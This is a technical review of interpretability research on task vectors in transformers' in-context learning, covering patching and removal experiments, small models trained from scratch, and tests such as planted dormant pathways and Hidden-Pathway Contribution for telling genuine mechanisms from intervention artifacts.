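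The vector matches a single demonstration only for knowledge tasks. This is still consistent with the conjecture, since a blend of ten demonstrations could be clearer than a typical one. The 2026 conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives the conjecture a more fitting name, describing task vectors as "representative demonstrations" distilled from the originals.

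When the simplified transformers were trained without token deletions, their lowest error was about the same whether or not the prompts had arrow tokens. The task vectors that formed at the arrows were present in ordinary runs and worked when inserted, but the models didn't need them, so they failed the necessity condition. The vectors become useful when training randomly deletes tokens, because a summary at the arrow can then replace a lost demonstration. The paper suggests that position encodings and normalisation may disturb language models enough to make similar backups worthwhile. This could explain why the vectors form, but it doesn't show how much language models rely on them.

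### Small models trained from scratch

Researchers who train a small transformer know exactly which tasks its training data contains and can vary the model's design. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* took this approach with GPT-2-style models. In its linear regression task, each prompt has six hidden weights w, each input x is a list of six numbers, and the output is w · x. The model has to infer w from up to 63 input-output pairs.

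The experimenters took the vector from the position of the latest output, before the next query appeared, and inserted it at a placeholder token in front of a query with no demonstrations. Unlike a state at the last arrow, this vector can't depend on the query, so the procedure matches Hendel and colleagues' A(S) more closely than their own procedure did. In a three-layer model, the mean squared error was about 0.25 with the vector, somewhat lower with the demonstrations themselves, and about 1.2 for random predictions. A task vector can therefore form through ordinary training, with no exposure to human language.

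The task vector formed only under some conditions. When the prompts had a separate arrow between input and output, as in Hendel and colleagues' experiments, the paper found no evidence of task encoding. It suggests that a pretrained model has already learned what an arrow means and can use it to collect information about the task, while for a new model the arrow is only a filler token. But *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found that simplified transformers did form vectors at their arrows, so the format doesn't prevent task vectors in every architecture.

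The paper also varied the models from three to eight layers and the problems from four to nine dimensions. The vectors were strongest in models with three to five layers on lower-dimensional problems. In deeper models, the task information was spread over several layers, and none stood out. The paper's explanation is that a deeper model may compute something close to the least-squares solution in one pass, making a stored summary less necessary. Longer prompts could also weaken the vector. In a four-layer model on five-dimensional problems, the vector worked best after about four examples and then became less effective, although further examples gave the model more information about w.

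In ordinarily trained eight-layer models, the vector performed almost at random, yet the models still learned from demonstrations. To make a vector form, the paper added a second term to the training loss:

loss = error with demonstrations + error on a bare query after inserting h

h is the model's state at a chosen layer after it has read some demonstrations. When that layer was in the middle of the model or later, the vector then worked nearly as well as the demonstrations. Performance with demonstrations stayed about the same as under ordinary training.

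Two eight-layer models can be equally good at in-context learning, one with a working vector and the other without. Ordinary training rewards only the right answer, whether the model gathers the task in one state, spreads it over several layers, or works out the answer from the examples without storing the task separately. If good in-context learning required a strong vector in one place, the extra loss term would have been unnecessary. This is evidence that ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a vector, but it doesn't show how often one forms. Training on varied text may encourage a model to summarise the task in ways that training on regression does not, and many models trained on such text do respond well to copied states.

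The extra term also does not guarantee that the model uses its vector when demonstrations are present. It rewards a good response to an inserted state, which a model could produce through a separate pathway for queries without demonstrations. There are signs that the training affects ordinary runs too. Models trained with the extra term adapted much better when the rule changed at the sixth example of a modular arithmetic task, and they were more robust to wrong labels in prompts from artificial languages. Removing the state from runs with demonstrations would test more directly whether the model relies on it.

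In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) carried out that kind of removal in small models. They trained transformers on rolls of a biased die, Markov chains (where each token's probabilities depend on the previous token), and linear regression. The hidden task was the die's bias, the chain's transition probabilities or the regression weights. Three common tasks made up 90% of the training data, and many rare ones shared the rest. A task vector here is the model's average state late in the sequence on one common task, minus the average over all the common tasks.

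Yan and colleagues projected the states onto the subspace spanned by these vectors and subtracted that part during ordinary runs. They did the same with a second subspace, nearly perpendicular to the first, which they had found by searching for directions important to the rare tasks. The table gives the share of the benefit from context that each intervention destroyed, in per cent:

| Sequences | Task vectors: common tasks | Task vectors: new tasks | Second subspace: common tasks | Second subspace: new tasks |
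|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 211 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Markov chains | 132 | 13 | 2 | 100 |
| Regression | 84 | −1 | 3 | 85 |

Random subspaces of the same size as the second one had effects of only 2–3%. In these models, task vectors are necessary for tasks that were common in training and nearly irrelevant to new ones. For new tasks, the models rely on states that encode statistics of the sequence so far, such as how often each face of the die has come up. For the second subspace, Yan and colleagues subtracted more than the whole component, which reverses it instead of just deleting it. The size of the effects may therefore overstate what deletion alone would do, but their selectivity is harder to explain this way.

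The models learned the second way of working, estimating new tasks, only when the training data contained many rare tasks. With few, they treated every sequence as a mixture of the tasks they knew. Whether a language model uses a task vector may likewise depend on how familiar the task is. This would fit Zheng and colleagues' results, since antonyms and capitals are common in ordinary text and an arbitrary rule about string length is not. So far this explanation rests on analogy. Yan and colleagues found that, in pretrained models, unnatural variants of word tasks produced states nearly perpendicular to those of familiar tasks. However, they describe this evidence as observational, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular anyway.

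They also built a task for which no fixed vector forms. Each sequence gradually reveals a hidden string of 20 balanced brackets, scattered among random filler tokens. A transformer learned to predict these sequences almost optimally, but its states did not settle around one point for each hidden string. At positions where a bracket closes one opened much earlier, the hidden string and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation between states, while the full sequence of brackets so far explained about 97%. The states therefore encode a history that changes with every bracket, and averaging them over many runs would lose it.

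### Three readings of a failed patch

When a copied state fails to restore a task, the model may have no task state and may instead answer each query by comparing it with individual examples. It might also have a task state spread over several positions or layers, so that copying one piece is not enough. Or it might have a single task vector that the experimenter missed by copying from the wrong layer, position or prompt.

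Tests that patch or remove one position at a time can easily miss a task state spread across several positions. Suppose that eight answer positions each add one point towards the right answer, and that the model needs five points to get it right. Copying one position into an uninformative run supplies only one point, which is too few, and deleting one from an ordinary run leaves seven, which is still enough. The answer changes only when at least five positions are copied or at least four are deleted. Zheng and colleagues' results resemble this pattern, since accuracy rose as they patched more positions and fell gradually as they reset them.

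Patching many positions at once can succeed even if the model has no task state, because it restores the examples that the model compares with the query. Whether the result shows a task state therefore depends on what the copied states contain. The projection experiment favours a rule spread across positions over a set of stored examples, but not decisively.

If the experimenter looked in the wrong place, a wider search should find the vector. The search can cover more layers, positions and attention heads, as well as other ways of constructing the vector. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Hu and colleagues build a task vector as a weighted sum of attention heads, with weights learned by gradient descent, instead of picking a few heads and weighting them equally.

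However, when a search has more freedom, we can learn less from its success about why the earlier patch failed. The vectors that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch are an example. A wider search can show that the earlier patch missed an existing task state only if it finds a state that the model itself computed.

The three main failures in this section probably have different causes. For string length, the best explanation is that the rule is spread over the answer positions, with a weaker trace at the last arrow. For letter case, the copied state may have come from a run whose query called for the opposite change, which would make the test misleading even if the model uses a vector every time. The cause is less clear for the eight-layer regression models. The search covered every layer, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the failure. But it copied only one layer's state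 at a time, so the task could be spread over several layers, or the model could solve the regression directly without ever storing the task.

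## Tests that separate a real mechanism from an intervention artifact

The normal readout condition requires that later layers respond to an inserted vector by their usual route. Few experiments on task vectors have tested this, partly because nobody knows for certain which route a real model normally uses. Liu and Chen avoided this problem by building abnormal routes into existing models, so they knew exactly which interventions depended on those routes.

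### Planting dormant pathways

The experiments intervene on GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B, using two tasks with two possible answers each. In the agreement task, the model continues phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues phrases like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each intervention edits one residual-stream state, for instance to make the model treat "king" as "queen".

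A planted unit sits in a later layer and computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the normalised input to that layer's MLP at the final token and u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value that u · x reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes x further along u switches the unit on, as a large enough vector did with the dormant term in the toy network.

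Each modified model has 24 planted units, some of which push towards the answer the experimenter is aiming for. The easiest pathways to spot are new units that write directly to the answer. Others drive either one or 64 existing neurons beyond their usual values. The hardest to spot act through 128 neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through those units instead of the real mechanism. They tested 1,405,500 interventions this way, including full patches, differences between averages multiplied by up to 5, and directions found by gradient descent.

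### Distance from natural states is a poor guide

The obvious way to catch wrong-route successes is to measure how far the edited state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and a local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states.

They scored each measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-route success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Suppose two wrong-route successes lie at distances 2 and 5 from the natural states, and three genuine ones lie at 3, 4 and 6. The wrong-route success is farther away in two of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33.

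On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-route successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger edit. Reversing the measure wouldn't help, because the Pythia models' scores on the agreement task ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, the highest for any model or task.

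| AUROC among successful interventions | Pathway visible in individual neurons | Every neuron within its range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping each neuron to its range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after a local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

A researcher who presents a successful patch as evidence needs to know whether that success is genuine, and the table shows that distance is a poor test of this. Distance looks more useful when failed interventions are included. Over all interventions, the local-PCA distance scored 0.53 to 0.84 at identifying those that got most of their margin from a planted pathway.

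*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, already relies on such a measure. It uses Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the average while allowing for correlations. The library labels a patch pernicious if the patched activation lies more than 2 units away and the patch changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. A patch that succeeds in reversing the model's preference always meets the second condition, so its label depends on distance alone. The distance threshold is also very low unless the library corrects for dimension, because ordinary activations with 4,096 entries typically lie about √4,096 = 64 units from their average.

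*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edits to Gemma 3 left activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and lengths within about 10% of them. Similar edits at other positions did not have the same effect, which is stronger evidence that general disruption is unlikely. However, a dormant pathway that reads one particular position would produce the same pattern.

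Training an intervention to keep edited states close to natural ones has a similar limitation. Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls edited states towards averages of natural ones, which reduced the divergence in a Llama-based model without lowering accuracy. They caution that a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Clamping the layers after the patch

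Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patched site. For every later MLP neuron at the final token, they record the range of values it takes in unpatched runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run and clamp any neuron outside its range to the nearest limit. They clamp layer by layer, so each layer's input reflects the earlier clamps.

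Let m be the patched run's margin in favour of its answer, and m_c the margin after clamping. Then

HPC = max(0, m − m_c) / typical margin in unpatched runs

Suppose a patched run favours "she" by a margin of 6, clamping reduces the margin to 1.5, and a typical unpatched margin is 5. The score is (6 − 1.5)/5 = 0.9, so activity outside the natural range supplied nearly a full typical margin. But the model would still answer "she" without that activity. A margin that fell from 4.5 to 0 would also score 0.9 but leave no preference for "she", so the clamped margin, m_c, is worth reporting alongside the score.

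Edits in directions that later layers don't use have no effect on HPC, because they don't change any downstream neuron. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each measure's threshold to catch 90% of the pernicious edits. At those thresholds, three distance measures also flagged at least 93% of the harmless edits, while HPC flagged none.

In the language models, HPC identified wrong-route successes with an AUROC of at least 0.82 whenever individual neurons left their range. Much of this was to be expected, because for pathways made of new, normally silent units, clamping does nearly the same thing as switching the units off, which is how Liu and Chen had labelled the successes. They treat these results as a sanity check.

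The harder test uses a pathway that keeps every neuron within its normal range. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 in unpatched runs, but their sum never exceeds 1. Setting both to 1 creates a combination the model never produces, but clamping each neuron to its normal range would not change it. HPC scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on such pathways in the three larger models.

A variant first projects each layer's activity onto a surface fitted to the 30 most similar unpatched runs, which lets it detect unusual combinations. It scored 0.73–0.85 in the Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen. On the gender task it scored 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, about the same as guessing. Liu and Chen call this kind of pathway an open problem.

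### Searches that find the wrong route

Grant and colleagues, like many others, use distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent on the outcome of interventions. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted pathways that were visible in individual neurons, those pathways supplied most of the margin in 81–100% of its successes on the gender task. On the agreement task, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. DAS optimizes for the right answer, so it uses whichever pathway produces that answer more easily.

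Adding a penalty for unnatural downstream activity helped in GPT-2, the only model it was tried on. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate dropped only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the search was barred from the directions that carried the genuine signal, it succeeded less often with the penalty, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on that task still relied on planted pathways.

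Yang and colleagues learn their task vectors using the same kind of search, so those vectors could also act through a dormant pathway. Adding the penalty when training the vectors might reduce that risk.

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the original models, without planted pathways. They measured the share of successful interventions that scored above 1, meaning that activity outside the natural range supplied more than a typical margin. For full patches, differences between averages, and ordinary searches, this share was at most 0.8% in every model and task, and zero in Qwen. Even differences multiplied by up to 5 rarely depended on such activity.

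Liu and Chen then excluded the most prominent directions from the search. In Pythia 6.9B, the search still succeeded 2,232 times when they excluded only one component and the previously found direction, and none of those successes scored above 1. But in Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task scored above 1. Liu and Chen call these candidates for wrong-route successes because they can't confirm them without a planted pathway.

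They repeated the count in the models with planted pathways to see what it could miss. It caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when all neurons stayed within it. The threshold of 1 is also strict, since the example above, with a score of 0.9, would not count. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are good evidence that standard patches on these tasks don't rely on individual neurons behaving abnormally, but they provide little evidence about unusual combinations.

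These tasks involve agreement and pronouns, not in-context learning. The patched prompts also closely resemble the source prompts, whereas inserting a task vector into "clean →" makes a much larger change. HPC examines only MLP neurons at the final position, but a task vector might work by changing which positions attention heads attend to. So we can't assume the low rates apply to task vectors.

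### Finding and removing the state

A test for task vectors could start with two tasks that share their inputs:

> hot → cold, big → small, clean →

> hot → warm, big → large, clean →

Given the query "clean", the model should answer "dirty" after antonym demonstrations and a synonym such as "tidy" after synonym demonstrations. Researchers would record the hidden state at the final arrow, at every layer, in many unpatched runs of both tasks, then look for a difference that also separates the tasks in new prompts. They should also check the query and the demonstrations' outputs, since the arrow may not be the only position that encodes the rule.

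Besides the probing and clustering experiments, several studies have looked for task representations in unpatched runs. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) first used interventions on zero-shot runs to find a small subspace that produces task-specific answers, then found that demonstrations move the hidden states of unpatched runs towards the same subspace. In 12 pretrained models, Yan and colleagues found that states generally moved towards the average for their task as the number of demonstrations grew. But this kind of search can be misleading, because a state may hold a redundant, readable copy of the task that later layers don't use.

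The next step is to remove the difference between the tasks while leaving the demonstrations and the rest of the state intact. Let d be the direction from the average synonym state to the average antonym state, scaled to length 1, and let c be the midpoint between the averages. The edit is

h := h − [d · (h − c)] d

Setting d · h to the midpoint between the two tasks' averages removes the task difference along d and changes the hidden state h less than setting it to zero would. Suppose d · h averages 12 in antonym runs and 10 in synonym runs. Setting it to zero would move an antonym state by 12 on average, six times the difference between the tasks, and could damage other computations. Setting it to 11 would remove the difference while moving the state by only 1. With more than two tasks, a subspace would replace the single direction.

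Yan and colleagues ran a related removal test in small transformers, and the damage was largely confined to tasks common in training. They write that causal tests in pretrained models are still needed. Removing whole attention heads, or hundreds of features, is less specific.

If removing a task vector does not reduce accuracy, the model may be using another copy of the rule. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found that adding noise to the last demonstration token's state at any layer of Llama 3.2 3B left accuracy unchanged, although a classifier could identify the task perfectly from that state. The model could evidently rely on information elsewhere.

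### Swapping natural values

Instead of erasing the difference, researchers can swap it. They would take the antonym value of d · h from one run and put it into a synonym run, leaving everything else in place:

h := h + [d · (h_antonym − h)] d

The inserted value then has its natural size. If the model uses it, the answer should shift from "tidy" towards "dirty". The source and receiving prompts should have the same format, because Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation differ between formats.

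*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses a test of this kind for facts about people. It swaps the component along a probe's direction for birth year between two runs of Llama 2 7B, then checks whether the predicted decade moves towards the source person's. The paper compares probe directions with its causal reference, a direction found by DAS. Liu and Chen's results suggest checking that reference too, since DAS may have found a dormant pathway.

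In their small transformers, Yan and colleagues replaced the task component with random mixtures of three task vectors and compared the output distribution with the one predicted by the same mixture of tasks. The KL divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ, fell from 0.11 without the intervention to 0.03 with it for die rolls, and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. When they matched the vectors to the wrong tasks, the intervention failed, even though the vectors lay in the same plane. These results support a much more precise claim than a changed answer after a task swap would, because the mixture determines the whole predicted distribution in advance.

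Hendel and colleagues copied whole states between tasks, and Tang and colleagues copied the part of a state that lay in a concept subspace. Both shifted answers towards the inserted task. No one seems to have swapped only the difference between the states of two closely matched tasks, at its natural size. The swap should also happen early enough that the state contains the rule but not yet the answer to the query, because otherwise it may simply insert the answer.

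Swapping in a state from another run at one position can fail because other positions still hold the original rule. Cheng and Zhang tried to make the model capitalise words in prompts whose demonstrations repeated them unchanged. Replacing the state at the last demonstration token or the first query token never worked at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the states at all the demonstrations' outputs in layer 8 worked 94% of the time.

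That was one of their best task pairs. Across all 56 pairs, the average was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Cheng and Zhang take this as evidence that the outputs together hold a template for the answer's format. But they didn't patch the last token of the prompt, where Hendel and colleagues took their task vectors from. Their results therefore show that several positions can jointly determine the task, but don't rule out a usable task vector at the last token.

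### Cutting off the demonstrations

Blocking later attention to the demonstrations shows how much they still affect the output after the swap. If the last-position state contributes 3 points and rereading contributes 2, as in the example with "going" and "went", inserting the antonym value into a synonym run gives "dirty" a margin of 3 − 2 = 1. With the demonstrations blocked from the next layer onwards, the margin should rise to 3. If the contributions are additive, the increase of 2 measures the effect of rereading.

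Sia and colleagues have run the blocking part of this test on ordinary translation and code generation, but combining it with a swap of task values is still a proposal. The mask also shifts attention to the remaining tokens. Blocking an equally long stretch of irrelevant text would help measure that effect.

The mask doesn't remove any copy of the rule at the query's tokens. In the example, a copy worth 1 point would reduce the margin after blocking from 3 to 2. Researchers could check for such a copy by also swapping the task value at the query's tokens. The model can also get the rule from an instruction, so *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* compares runs with no instruction, with the instruction visible, and with the instruction masked along with the examples.

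### Checking the route and the content

Once a swap works, HPC could test whether the swap depends on abnormal activity in later layers. No one appears to have applied HPC to task vectors, and it would need some changes. Liu and Chen compare runs that share one of two possible answers, but antonym runs give a different answer for almost every query. The reference could instead be unpatched antonym runs in the same format, with the margin measured between "dirty" and the synonym. Researchers should also clamp the outputs and attention patterns of later heads, since the MLP neurons are only part of the route the effect could take.

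Using receiving prompts with demonstrations would keep the reference fair, because later heads have far fewer positions to attend to in a zero-shot prompt and could leave their usual range for reasons unrelated to the vector. Redundancy is also a problem. When clamping weakens one component, later ones may compensate, so m_c may not show how much the normal route would have contributed. Liu and Chen warn that this can make a model look more dependent on abnormal activity than it is.

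The remaining check is whether the inserted value specifies the task or just one answer. When the query changes from "clean" to "big" and the value stays the same, the model's favoured answer should change from "dirty" to "small". Hendel and colleagues in effect did this by copying states from runs with dummy queries and testing them on other queries. A vector that only promotes "dirty" would fail this check, but a dormant pathway that triggers the model's real antonym circuit would pass, so the check can't replace clamping.

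Shih and colleagues also added their function vectors only after the final layer, where the vectors could affect the scores directly but no later layer could process them. The effects were close to zero in both models, which suggests that the vectors need later layers to work. This test was part of a supplementary comparison that they consider inconclusive because another of its controls did not meet a numerical tolerance.

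Remapping the labels makes the test stricter. Some prompts could label positive film reviews 0 and negative ones 1, while others reverse the labels. If a state holds the mapping, copying it from one kind of prompt to the other should reverse the answers to both positive and negative reviews. A vector that only favours label 1 would improve the answers for one kind of review and worsen them for the other. The amplified function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested didn't follow remapped labels. Repeating the test with states of natural size, taken from prompts that demonstrate each mapping, is still a proposal.

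Both checks can mislead if the model has another way to reach the answer. It might answer "dirty" because that word often occurs with the query word, or it might recover the label mapping from the demonstrations. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing queries that the model gets wrong without the inserted value and by repeating the checks with the demonstrations blocked.

### What the possible explanations predict

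| Test | One task vector in use | Task spread over several states | Intervention artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate in unpatched runs | One state separates matched tasks | Several states each hold part of the rule | No close match, or a match that later layers ignore |
| Remove the task difference | This task suffers; others mostly survive | Little harm at one position, more when several are edited | Little or no harm |
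| Swap natural values | One swap changes the task | Several swaps are needed | No effect at natural size, or an effect by an abnormal route |
| Block the demonstrations | The task survives, and a swap has more effect | The task may survive through states at the query | The ordinary run may fail while the inserted vector still works |
| Clamp later activity | The swap still works | The joint swap still works | The effect shrinks or disappears |
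| Change the query or labels | The answer follows both | The answer follows both after a joint swap | The answer may stay tied to certain words |

No single row is decisive. If removing the state doesn't hurt performance but a natural-sized swap works, even under clamping, the model may have a second route to the answer. The next step would be to disable both routes together. If the swap's effect is an artifact, doing so shouldn't hurt performance either.

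Removing connections one at a time can easily miss such a component, as one of Shih and colleagues' state-tracking experiments shows. In the D8 version, no single attention connection accounted for more than 24% of the model's preference for the edited state. Cutting one connection in layer 23 lowered the preference score by only 0.069 on its own, but by 0.258 after they had cut three others. Together, the four cuts removed 68.7% of the effect on average.

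Removing several connections at once might do damage just because of how many are removed, so Shih and colleagues compared removing their four chosen connections with removing 1,000 random sets of four. Removing the chosen set lowered the score by 0.532, compared with a median of 0.055 for the random sets, and the unedited model performed well. A test of task vectors that removes several states at once would also need to remove random sets of the same size and measure the effect on tasks that should not depend on the removed states.
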